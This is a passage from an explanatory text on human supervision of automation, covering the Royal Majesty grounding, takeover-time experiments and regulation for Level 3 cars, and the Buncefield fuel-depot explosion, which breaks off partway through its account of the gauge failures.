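Having more drivers does not change the comparison, because the total effort of checking and the total harm from failures both grow with the size of the fleet. If a check took 1 unit of effort and a failure did only 1,000 units of harm in all, not checking would still be the better policy overall. It becomes unsafe for other reasons, one being that the driver bears only part of the harm from a crash. If the harm to everybody, including pedestrians and other drivers, comes to 20,000 units, not checking does 2 units of harm on average, which is more than the effort of checking. Every driver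 ought to check in that case, although it still isn't worth the effort for the driver alone. A regulator may also limit how many people a system can kill, however much effort drivers would save by exceeding that limit.

The calculation also assumes that operators know the failure rate. After 1,000 checks without a failure, an operator has little idea whether the true rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. If it were 1 in 1,000, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no failures. So an operator could easily stop checking a machine that fails often enough to justify checking.

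One attempt to apply the argument to data went against the operators. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a multi-task flight simulation with one automated task. When applied to results from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a way that incurred higher penalties. This suggests they were not just saving effort sensibly. But in this model, unlike in the calculation above, the best pattern of checking is the same however reliable the automation is. The result also depends heavily on the penalties the modeller chooses, and the participants may have had quite different ones in mind.

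### The Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. The weather was clear and the sea was calm. The ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

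The ship had left Bermuda for Boston at about noon the day before. An autopilot steered it along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna began to separate at its connector. The cable lay unsecured on the roof of the bridge, where crew members sometimes walked, and somebody had painted over it at least twice. The investigators could not establish what had damaged the cable. The satellite signal came back briefly and then disappeared for good shortly after 13:11.

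Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. This method does not account for sideways drift from wind and current, and an east-north-easterly wind was pushing the ship off its track. The drift averaged only about half a mile an hour.

The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on its small screen for the rest of the voyage. But it was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat, and the installer had not connected it to an external alarm. All the watch officers testified that they knew what the letters meant but had not seen them before the grounding.

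The receiver also marked its positions as invalid in the data it sent to the autopilot. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had assumed that equipment using the data would check for this mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to check, because its engineers expected a GPS receiver without a satellite signal to send blank positions or none at all. The autopilot therefore accepted the estimates as real GPS positions and steered by them. The electronic map on the officers' radar screen kept showing the ship on its track.

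#### Checks that shared the same error

The autopilot had a loud alarm for this kind of problem, which sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate. When the GPS receiver also switched to dead reckoning, it used the same compass and speed log as the autopilot. The two estimates were almost identical, so the alarm did not sound while the error grew to 17 miles.

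The ship's master also required his officers to plot the position by hand on a paper chart every hour, and they did so using coordinates from the GPS receiver. The points on the chart therefore matched the map on the screen, and when the master came to the bridge, he compared the two and was satisfied. As in Bainbridge's warning about written logs, the officers copied numbers from a screen that also showed that the numbers were unreliable.

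The ship had one good independent source of position, a receiver for Loran-C, a navigation system that used radio stations on land. It showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, and the investigators found no evidence that it had malfunctioned earlier. If the drift was fairly steady, the GPS and Loran-C positions would have differed by two miles after about four hours, which is more than the officers considered normal anywhere on the route. The second officer said that he used Loran-C only as a backup for the GPS. The chief officer said that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, because the gap should by then have been around 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been making deliberate comparisons.

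The officers normally set the depth alarm to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the ship, but it was still at zero, the harbour setting. At the usual setting, it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

#### The last four hours

As the ship approached land, the officers no longer depended on instruments alone. The table lists what they and the lookouts could see and hear.

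| Time | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 to 19:20 | Radar shows a buoy where the chief officer expects the one marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | Glare from the sun hides it, and he assumes it is the right buoy |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light and then several high red lights | The second officer, now on watch, acknowledges the reports and does nothing more |
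| About 20:42 | A fishing boat radios a cruise ship at the Royal Majesty's true position | Nobody on the ship answers |
| About 21:45 | The next buoy has not appeared | The second officer tells the master that he has seen it |
| Soon after 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledges the report and does nothing more |
| About 22:20 | The ship veers suddenly and leans over | The second officer switches to manual steering |
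| 22:25 | The ship runs aground | |

The chief officer was unlucky. He probably mistook a buoy marking a wreck for the one he was expecting, 15 miles away, because it appeared at about the right time and place. The investigators also thought it reasonable that nobody answered the fishing boat, since its message was not urgent and gave a position far from where the second officer believed he was.

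The second officer's conduct is harder to excuse. He explained that he had reported seeing the missing buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had not picked it up. Ships in the traffic lanes cannot normally see the red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket. If he had changed the radar's range from 6 miles to 12, the island would have appeared on the screen.

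The accident involved two failings that supervisors are prone to, complacency and automation bias. The officers were complacent for more than a day, failing to look at the letters on the receiver or compare it with Loran-C. Automation bias appeared in the last few hours, when the second officer preferred the map to the contrary evidence in front of him. The NTSB said the officers were in effect "sailing the map display". It named their overreliance on the automation as part of the probable cause, together with poor training, the design of the equipment and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs.

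The NTSB cited the 1993 experiments when it discussed why the officers had monitored so poorly. The navigation system had been accurate for about three years, and the officers had learned from earlier problems to expect failures to be obvious. When something blocked the satellite signals, the map usually jumped about and the position alarm went off, which the officers called "chopping". They had reason to think that a steady map and a silent alarm meant good GPS data, and they had no experience of the receiver failing without a jumping map or an alarm.

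Moray and Inagaki's argument would still be hard to use in the officers' defense. Suppose that an undetected GPS failure would cause a $7 million grounding on only one voyage in 10,000. The average loss would be $700 per voyage, while comparing the two receivers every few hours would take an officer a few minutes in all, so the comparison was well worth making. The layout of the bridge did make the check harder, because the officer on watch had to leave his console and walk to the chart room. Moving the two displays to the console would have made officers more likely to glance at them.

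### Keeping supervisors attentive

A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice cannot overcome it. Routine practice may even make it worse, because each uneventful watch gives the operator another reason not to check. The Royal Majesty's second officer had learned the system in three weeks of on-the-job training under normal conditions, so he had probably seen very few malfunctions.

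Training that includes real failures works better than warnings alone. In an experiment that Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey reported in 2008, people used an automated aid to diagnose faults. Those who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training checked it more carefully afterwards than those who had only been told it could be wrong, but they still did not check everything they should have. Seeing one kind of failure may also leave people unprepared for another, as happened with chopping on the Royal Majesty.

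The 1993 experiments suggest a second remedy, which is to vary the automation's reliability. This seems hard to use outside a laboratory, because an operator would have to make a good system worse part of the time. Staged failures would avoid real danger but, as Bainbridge pointed out, they teach people to distrust the system.

A more practical idea is to give the job back to the person from time to time. This is a form of adaptive automation, in which the division of work changes during operation. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues describe it as a possible way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy tested it in 1996 with a similar flight simulation. Participants detected few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some then monitored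 the engines by hand for 10 minutes. After the automation took over again, they detected significantly more failures than participants who had no manual period. The improvement lasted until the experiment ended, about 40 minutes later.

This does not show whether 10 minutes of manual work would help for a week, or whether the effect would persist after fifty repetitions. The experiments on failure training were also short, while the Royal Majesty's master and two of its three watch officers had used their equipment for many months or years. The manual task also has to give the person information that is independent of the automation. Plotting the ship's position every hour was regular manual work, but it did no good because the numbers came from the automation.

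The NTSB's main technical recommendations relied less on the crew's attention. It wanted ships' navigation systems to compare positions from several independent receivers and warn the crew when they disagreed, and it wanted critical alarms to keep sounding until someone silenced them. It also asked for engineers to work out how each part could fail and what would follow. This method is standard in aviation and would probably have revealed the problem with the GPS receiver before the ship sailed. A comparison with Loran-C would very likely have prevented this grounding. But it would also have given the officers another alarm to rely on, and they had stopped checking the GPS themselves partly because their existing alarm was so dependable.

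## Taking back the wheel: takeover-time experiments and Level 3 cars

The officers of the Royal Majesty had more than a day to discover that their ship was off course. A driver in a Level 3 car gets a takeover request, so he usually doesn't have to discover the problem himself. But he may have been reading until then, and he has only seconds to take back control.

### The stages of a takeover

The driver has to notice the request, look up, understand what is happening on the road, get hands to the wheel and feet to the pedals, decide what to do, do it, and steady the car. The stages overlap, and people go through them in different orders.

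Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, timed several of these stages on a test track near Gothenburg. Their 33 drivers believed the car was driving itself, but a person in the back seat was controlling it with a concealed wheel and pedals. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz experiment. About half the drivers received the takeover request 9 seconds before the car would reach an obstacle, and the rest 18 seconds before.

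| Action | Average time after the request, 9-second budget | Average time after the request, 18-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First glance at the car's display | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| First hand on the wheel | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| First glance at the road ahead | 3.4 s | 2.9 s |
| Automation switched off | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Eyes settled on the road | 5.7 s | 9.3 s |

The drivers had a hand on the wheel after 2.7 seconds but took another three to seven seconds before they kept their eyes on the road. Those given more time to take over had time to look away again, so the 9.3 seconds they took doesn't mean that they were unable to concentrate sooner. Six of the 33 drivers switched the automation off without first glancing ahead, although some may already have been looking at the road when the request came.

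Drivers touch the wheel early in a takeover because it takes little thought. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and noted that the time drivers need to get physically ready hardly changes from one situation to another. The time until they deliberately steer or brake does change, so the review counts a takeover from that point. Researchers usually identify it as the moment the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

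Even a driver who deliberately turns the wheel may still not understand the traffic. For example, he can begin to steer round an obstacle without knowing about the lorry in the next lane. Later work by Pipkorn, cited by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, found that drivers can need at least 15 seconds before they watch the road as much as they do in ordinary manual driving.

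### The simulator experiments

In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either 5 or 7 seconds to take over from the automation and deal with an obstacle at 120 km/h. With 5 seconds, drivers took over after 2.10 seconds on average, which left them 2.9 seconds. With 7 seconds, they took over more slowly, after 2.89 seconds, but still had 4.1 seconds left. Compared with people who had been driving by hand all along, the drivers who took over steered later and strayed out of their lane more, and the forces on the car were two to three times as high.

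Later experiments commonly used a time budget of seven seconds, even though Gold and colleagues had found that drivers given that long had a poor grasp of the situation. In a 2019 review, Anthony McDonald and colleagues estimated that each extra second of budget lengthens the takeover time by 0.27 seconds, which leaves most of the added time for the manoeuvre.

In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton instead let drivers take over at their own pace, with no emergency. The takeover times had a long tail of slow responses, and Eriksson and Stanton concluded that 7 seconds might be too short for most drivers in practice. Unhurried drivers may not show how fast they could take over, but a Level 3 car may issue its request before the driver can see any danger. A driver who sees no danger will probably behave more like Eriksson and Stanton's participants than like Gold's.

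The largest collection of results is a 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues, which covers 129 studies. Its 520 average takeover times range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. Since each is an average, individual drivers must vary even more. People responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had no phone or other device in their hands, and when the request combined a visual message with sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect.

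The effect of traffic density is less settled. In a 2016 experiment by Moritz Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. But Dai, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover*, tested 51 people in a moving simulator and found that denser traffic significantly shortened takeover times. They suggested that differences in driving culture might explain the conflicting results. If so, a carmaker cannot assume that a takeover time measured in one country will hold in another.

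### Slow drivers matter more than average ones

Even with a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds, a budget of 7 or 10 seconds may be too short for some drivers. In a 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. Most takeover times are fairly short but a few are much longer, which is why Pipkorn and colleagues used a lognormal curve. With the mean and standard deviation from the 2018 experiment, a lognormal curve implies that about one driver in 20 would need more than 7 seconds and one in 125 would need more than 10. Under a symmetrical bell curve, only about one driver in 5,600 would need more than 10 seconds.

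If a driver needs 4 seconds to get around an obstacle after taking over, a 10-second budget leaves 6 seconds to take over, and about one driver in 11 would be too late.

The exact figures depend on the choice of curve, because an experiment with a few dozen people provides almost no direct evidence about an event that happens once in 125 takeovers. To be 95% confident that fewer than one takeover in 1,000 fails, an engineer would need to observe about 3,000 takeovers without a failure. The trials would also need drivers similar to those who will use the car, including tired drivers.

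### What simulators miss

Some evidence suggests that people respond faster in real cars than in simulators. Liang and colleagues' review compares the mean of 2.72 seconds from Zhang's meta-analysis with an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers that Francesca Favarò and colleagues collected from four manufacturers. That comparison probably overstates the difference, because many of the people in the manufacturers' cars are likely to have been test drivers who were already watching the road. Bazilinskyy and colleagues summarise better evidence from Wizard of Oz studies on public roads, in which people responded faster than in simulators and became faster still over several rides.

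The Gothenburg drivers, by contrast, took 4.4 to 5.0 seconds on average to switch the automation off, probably in part because they had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds. In most simulator studies, the driver takes control by braking or steering. *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles* (Karimi, Barbin and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods in tests with 30 drivers, who had 5 seconds to take over. The pedals generally gave the fastest and safest takeovers, while a button gave the slowest and left the least time before a collision. However, drivers are less likely to press a button by accident, such as with a knee, so designers have to weigh accidental takeovers against slow ones.

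Three of the Gothenburg drivers took much longer than the rest. Two failed to switch off the automation at the first attempt, because they pressed beside the buttons or let go too early. The third was using a phone and a notebook and had both feet on the seat. She had to put the things away and move her legs before she could drive. Many simulator experiments give people a standard task on a screen while they sit in a normal driving position, so they are unlikely to include a driver like her. Yet carmakers sell Level 3 cars on the promise that people can relax and do something else.

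Despite these delays, all the Gothenburg drivers avoided the obstacle, a balloon car that appeared when the vehicle in front changed lanes. Those who received the takeover request 18 seconds ahead steered more gently than a comparison group who had steered by hand with adaptive cruise control. Pipkorn and colleagues argue that many simulator studies make automation look worse than it is by issuing the request just as the hazard appears, so the driver has to find the wheel, look up and avoid a crash all at once. On the test track, the request came at least six seconds before the obstacle was in full view, so the drivers could find the wheel and look up first.

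The result is encouraging for cars that detect their limits early, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary customers. All the participants worked for Volvo, they had practised taking over several times that day, and the experimenters had told them to be ready. They also drove at 50 to 70 km/h for only half an hour. A takeover request would be more surprising after six months of uneventful commuting.

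Comparison with an earlier experiment shows how much the takeover request matters. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues had people supervise a nearly perfect Level 2 system for 30 minutes before they met the same kind of obstacle. The car gave no warning, and about a third of the drivers hit the obstacle, including some who had expected the car to act. None of the Level 3 drivers crashed, although they were allowed to look away, because the request made it clear that they now had to drive.

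Research on public roads has its own problems. Bazilinskyy and colleagues drove eight professional driving assessors through Dutch traffic jams in late 2024. The assessors sat in the back behind a dummy wheel and a screen showing the road. They received 88 takeover requests and took over another 43 times without being asked. They watched the traffic throughout, and the researchers concluded that using Level 3 safely requires active monitoring. But the researchers had told the assessors to monitor the system and say aloud what they noticed, so their attention is not surprising. Eight professionals following those instructions are a poor guide to how a commuter answering emails would behave.

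### How much time to give

A longer time budget could help slow drivers. Studies in Liang and colleagues' review recommend anything from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because some measure success by collisions and others by whether people felt comfortable. In one study of older drivers, participants preferred 45 seconds to 15. But if a request comes long before any visible problem, drivers may treat it as a false alarm and go back to what they were doing.

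A longer window also doesn't help drivers who fail to start taking over. *The Impact of Transition Window Duration on Nominal Transitions of Control* (Gaspar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) combined several simulator studies of routine handovers, of the kind that occur in slow traffic. Some drivers failed to take over with windows of 4, 6, 8 and 10 seconds. Failures were most common at 4 seconds, but drivers also did worse with 10 seconds than with 6, 8 or 15. Differences between the combined studies may explain some of this. Even when the window was longer, drivers needed to begin within a few seconds to succeed. How soon they first looked at the road and touched the wheel predicted whether they would succeed.

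An engineer could conclude from this that the request should be hard to ignore from the first second, and that there is good reason for the car to prepare to stop if it detects no movement from the driver after three or four seconds. Lack of movement by then is the best early evidence that the driver will not take over, so the car should not wait the full ten seconds before acting.

#### Budgets that adapt to the driver

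Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, propose giving each driver as much time as he needs, by predicting how long he will take and adding a buffer for the manoeuvre. They tested 57 people in a simulator at 100 km/h. Each person took over nine times, in three traffic densities and while doing three versions of a memory task, and always had 7 seconds to avoid a crash scene ahead.

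None of the drivers crashed, but heavier traffic made them brake harder, steer more sharply and feel less safe. The memory task had weaker effects, although it left drivers closer to a collision. Drivers performed best and felt most satisfied when they had 5 to 6 seconds left after taking over.

That last result is weaker than it looks. Since every driver had the same 7 seconds to take over, only those who took over within 1 to 2 seconds had 5 to 6 seconds left. They may have driven well because they were quick and skilled, or because the situation was easy, rather than because they had more time left. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to randomly assign drivers different amounts of time.

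After each takeover, participants also said how much more or less time they would have liked. Liang and colleagues turned the answers into a rule. If the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, the car adds 6.35 seconds, and otherwise it adds 5.30. A driver predicted to need 2 seconds gets 8.35, and one predicted to need 6 gets 11.30. The rule predicted people's stated preferences with an average error 13% smaller than that of a fixed 7 seconds.

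Oddly, the formula gives a budget of 9.35 seconds to a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds, but only 8.40 seconds to a slightly slower driver at 3.1 seconds. A smooth formula would avoid this. More importantly, nobody has driven with these adaptive budgets yet, and a preference for more time doesn't show that drivers would drive more safely with it.

The method also depends on predicting takeover times well, especially for the slowest drivers. Liang's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2026), found that drivers' own sense of their spare mental capacity strongly predicted takeover time, while detailed driver profiles added little. This is inconvenient for carmakers because a car can store a profile but cannot easily measure spare capacity. Sensors in the wheel and pedals are well proven, but they mostly detect a response that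 has already begun. A cabin camera could at least have detected the feet on the seat in Gothenburg.

A car that detects a hazard only 7 seconds ahead cannot give the driver 11 seconds' notice, however well it predicts takeover time, but it can gain some time by slowing down. At 130 km/h, a hazard 7 seconds away is about 253 metres ahead. If the car starts braking gently as it issues the request, at 2 metres per second squared, it will reach the hazard after 9.5 seconds, at about 62 km/h. Gentle braking may do more good than a better prediction because it helps every driver, including those whose takeover time the car predicts wrongly. In fast traffic, it creates some risk of a collision from behind.

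### Ten seconds as a rule: UN Regulation 157

Regulators had to set numerical limits before researchers had agreed on them. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The original version limited them to 60 km/h. Bazilinskyy and colleagues explain that an amendment adopted in 2022 allows up to 130 km/h, but only for systems that can change lanes while bringing the car to a safe stop.

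The regulation requires the system, while it is driving, to keep checking that the driver is in the seat and available, using signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. When the system approaches a limit, it must issue a takeover request. If the driver has not taken over after about ten seconds, the car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre and bring itself to a stop.

Going by the research above, most people will take over within ten seconds, but a noticeable minority will not. The minimal risk manoeuvre is for that minority, and it makes the rule much sounder than a fixed time allowance alone. If the driver has fallen asleep, the car stops instead of crashing. Aircraft certification also relies on assumed pilot response times, but an airliner cannot stop mid-flight if its pilots do not respond.

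The manoeuvre protects drivers who do nothing, but it gives less protection to one who grabs the wheel after nine seconds, switches off the automation and steers into a car he has not seen. By the system's criteria, that handover has succeeded. The availability checks do not solve this problem, because they establish only that somebody is there to receive the request. A driver absorbed in a film can pass them by blinking and moving his head, yet may not understand the road when he looks up.

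A car at 130 km/h covers 36.1 metres every second, or 361 metres in ten seconds. The table also includes the distance the car then needs to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | About 200 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | About 350 m |
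| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | About 525 m |

At 130 km/h, the car would have to identify a problem more than half a kilometre away to give the driver the full ten seconds and still be able to stop if he did not respond. Car sensors do not reliably detect a stationary object at that distance. Map data can identify some limits in advance, such as the end of a motorway or marked roadworks, but the car has to handle the rest itself by braking or changing lanes while the driver is still looking up. At higher speeds, a Level 3 car can therefore depend less on its driver for anything sudden and has to behave more like a Level 4 car.

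### Why Mercedes and BMW withdrew their systems

Mercedes-Benz and BMW both sold Level 3 systems that worked in this way. Drivers using Mercedes's Drive Pilot had ten seconds to take over. InsideEVs reported that in January 2026 Mercedes paused the system, which had been the only one of its kind in the United States. BMW dropped its Personal Pilot L3 from the updated 7 Series that spring. The table compares the two systems with the Level 2 assistant BMW planned for the updated car.

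| System | Level | Top speed | Other conditions | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes Drive Pilot in the US | 3 | 64 km/h (40 mph) | Certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight | $2,500 a year, plus the hardware |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | 3 | 60 km/h | Motorways, but not in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry weather below 3°C | €6,000 |
| BMW Motorway Assistant | 2 | 130 km/h | The driver must keep watching the road | €1,450, including some city functions |

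The American details come from TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* (2026), and the BMW details come from BMWBLOG and electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). In Germany, Drive Pilot worked at speeds of up to 95 km/h.

BMW's stated reasons were limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving* (2026). Padeanu (2026) reported in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that the company was still citing weak demand in November while continuing to develop the technology. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it had reassessed the value to customers and the difficulty of certifying a system state by state in the US.

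These reasons are easy to believe. Suppose someone keeps a BMW for four years and spends half an hour in suitable traffic jams on 200 days a year. His €6,000 buys 400 hours of free time, at €15 an hour. A driver who spends only an hour a month in such jams pays €125 an hour. The Level 2 assistant costs about a quarter as much and works at normal motorway speed, but the driver cannot read while using it.

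Some commentators think the handover played a part. Autoblog's *BMW 7 Series Drops ‘Eyes-Off’ Driving as Mercedes Builds S-Class Robotaxi* (2026) describes Mercedes's plans for a driverless taxi as a way of skipping the problem of handing control back to a driver. The companies' reported explanations do not mention this, but that proves little because a carmaker has no reason to advertise doubts about its customers' reactions. WardsAuto's report that Mercedes is developing another Level 3 system, for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h), is better evidence against the idea. The company would be unlikely to attempt Level 3 at twice the speed if it had given up on it because of the handover.

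Buyers thought the product expensive and rarely usable, and slow human takeovers were probably part of the reason it was. According to Mercedes, turning its new Level 2 system into a Level 3 system will mainly require backup systems for steering, braking and power. A Level 2 driver is supposed to react at once if the power steering fails, but a Level 3 driver may need ten seconds or may not respond at all, so the car has to keep steering and braking after a fault. The low speed limits likewise reduced how far ahead the car had to see.

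Carmakers other than Mercedes and BMW have also stepped back from Level 3. CarExpert reports that Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Alfa Romeo, did so because of technical difficulties, low demand and cost, and that Honda dropped its traffic-jam system.

Replacing Level 3 with advanced Level 2 keeps the handover but removes the guaranteed warning. The driver is supposed to be watching already, but he may be travelling at 130 km/h with his hands off the wheel. If he notices a problem three seconds before the car reaches it, he has 108 metres. The comparison between the two test-track experiments suggests that relying on the driver's attention instead of a warning may be a bad choice, because a third of the people watching an excellent Level 2 system crashed and none of those who received a Level 3 request did. One obstacle on a test track cannot settle which design is safer on real roads, but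 it is enough to reject the idea that dropping from Level 3 to Level 2 is automatically more cautious.

### China moves towards Level 3

While the German companies were withdrawing their systems, China was preparing to allow more of them. It gave two Level 3 models conditional approval in 2025 (Cheng, 2026, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*). In June 2026 an official of SAE-China, the country's society of automotive engineers, said Level 3 was necessary for selling automated passenger cars in large numbers (Gasgoo, 2026, *L3 is essential for mass commercialization of autonomous driving in passenger vehicles*). Volkswagen began Level 3 tests in Hefei and hopes to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

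A crash in March 2025 had already made the handover a public issue in China. A Xiaomi SU7 with its Level 2 system switched on was travelling at about 116 km/h at night on an expressway in Anhui province when it approached roadworks that closed its lane. According to Xiaomi's published timeline, the car warned of an obstacle, the driver took control about a second later, and the car hit a concrete barrier between two and four seconds after the warning. Three people died. A one-second takeover is extremely fast by the standards of the experiments, but the car covers only 64 to 129 metres in two to four seconds at that speed, and the driver had to understand the roadworks, brake and steer within that distance. Reacting faster could have gained her very little, but a warning ten seconds earlier would have given her more than 300 extra metres.

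In August 2026, China published GB 44721-2026, a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 passenger and goods vehicles that is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026) describes its main requirements. The system must drive at least as safely as a qualified and attentive person, and the manufacturer must tell users about the system's limits and about when their role changes. A Level 3 system must also monitor whether the driver is able to take over.

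That last requirement aims to do more than check that the driver is present. Applied strictly, it would cover the woman in Gothenburg with her feet on the seat, who was awake and available but needed several seconds before she could drive. How much it achieves will depend on what manufacturers have to measure, since a camera that only detects sleep could satisfy a loose version of the rule. Hands, posture and closed eyes are fairly easy to detect. It is much harder to tell whether someone could make sense of a busy road within a few seconds, and Liang and colleagues' review classes the measurement of drivers' mental states as still emerging.

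The standard also specifies when and how a car must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. The draft published in February required a Level 3 car whose driver ignored the takeover request to move out of the way of traffic and stop, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026). This is harder than stopping in the lane, but safer on a fast road. A car that can do it reliably needs its driver much less, which again brings Level 3 closer to Level 4.

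Authorities will check compliance by reviewing the company's safety management, auditing its safety documents for the vehicle, and having an independent laboratory test the system in simulation, on a proving ground and on the road. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026) describes the standard as aligned with the UN regulation on automated driving adopted in June 2026 but more detailed. The laboratory can test whether the car issues its takeover request and stops itself correctly, but how often real owners will take over badly would be hard to measure, because that would require thousands of takeovers by people who had grown used to the car.

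Lawmakers also have to decide who is responsible when a handover goes wrong. China's draft revision of its Road Traffic Safety Law contains a chapter on automated driving. According to an unofficial English guide, the *Page-Aligned Guide to Automated-Driving Provisions*, Article 95 puts a vehicle back under the ordinary rules when the automation is inactive or only assisting the driver.

This makes the moment of handover legally important. If a driver switches off the automation two seconds before a crash, the ordinary rules would apply at impact, even though the car may have caused the situation and the driver may barely have looked up. A strict reading would also reward a manufacturer whose system hands over at the last moment. A court could avoid both results by considering when the takeover request came and whether an ordinary driver could have recovered in the time available. It would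 need a record of the request, the driver's response and the car's speed. It would also have to decide how many seconds are enough, and the experiments suggest allowing more time than a driver takes to put a hand on the wheel.

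## Operators and alarms in process plants: the Buncefield explosion

Early on 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot, north-west of London, and the vapour exploded. The tank's gauge had failed two and a half hours before the overflow, so the supervisors had far longer to act than a driver taking over from a Level 3 car, who has about ten seconds. The tank also had a switch that was supposed to stop the filling automatically, but it did not.

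### How a control room divides the work

Plant designers usually arrange protection in layers. A control system handles normal operation by measuring a temperature, flow or level, comparing it with a target and adjusting a valve. If a reading leaves its normal range, an alarm sounds and an operator is supposed to find the cause and correct it. If the reading moves further out of range, an independent safety trip automatically shuts down that part of the plant. The trip should have its own sensor and circuits, so that a fault in the control system can't disable it too.

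*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats the sensor, the alarm, the person and the valve as a single safety function, because an alarm protects people only if someone acts on it. A company that wants to claim that such an alarm cuts risk by more than a factor of ten must meet the stricter standard that also covers automatic trips.

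A trip is idle almost all the time. HSE's *Control systems* calls this low-demand operation, meaning that the trip is needed no more than once a year, and engineers rate such a trip by how likely it is to fail when needed. Suppose a trip fails one time in 100 and is needed once in ten years. It will fail to stop the hazard about once in 1,000 years. If operators come to use the same trip as the normal way to stop filling a tank, and need it every week, the tank will overflow about once every two years, even though the trip is no more likely to fail each time it is needed.

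### The overflow at Buncefield

Britain's regulators, the COMAH Competent Authority, published their account of the explosion, *Buncefield*, after the criminal trials had ended. A pipeline began delivering unleaded petrol to Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres, at 18:50 on the Saturday. At 03:05 the tank's gauge stuck, so the control room reading stopped rising while petrol continued to flow in.

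The gauging system had three alarms, set at successively higher levels. All three took their reading from the same gauge, so none sounded. The independent high-level switch, set above them, should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines and set off a final alarm, but it did neither.

At 05:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the tank's roof. The air was still, and a cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and passers-by noticed it and alerted the staff. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. More than 40 people were injured. Nobody died, but the industrial estate next door would have been far busier on a weekday. The fire burned for five days and engulfed more than 20 tanks.

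Shortly before the explosion, the pipeline's flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour, and nobody told the supervisors. Even at the lower rate, about 1.4 million litres would have entered Tank 912 between the gauge sticking and the overflow, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity. A level reading that stayed constant while that much fuel arrived would have been an obvious sign of a fault to anyone watching it. But the supervisors had one screen for all the tanks and could fully view only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows.

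### Why every safeguard was weak

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. At other times they called the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, which never properly identified the cause. Because each fix worked for a while, the staff did not enter the sticking in the electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened.

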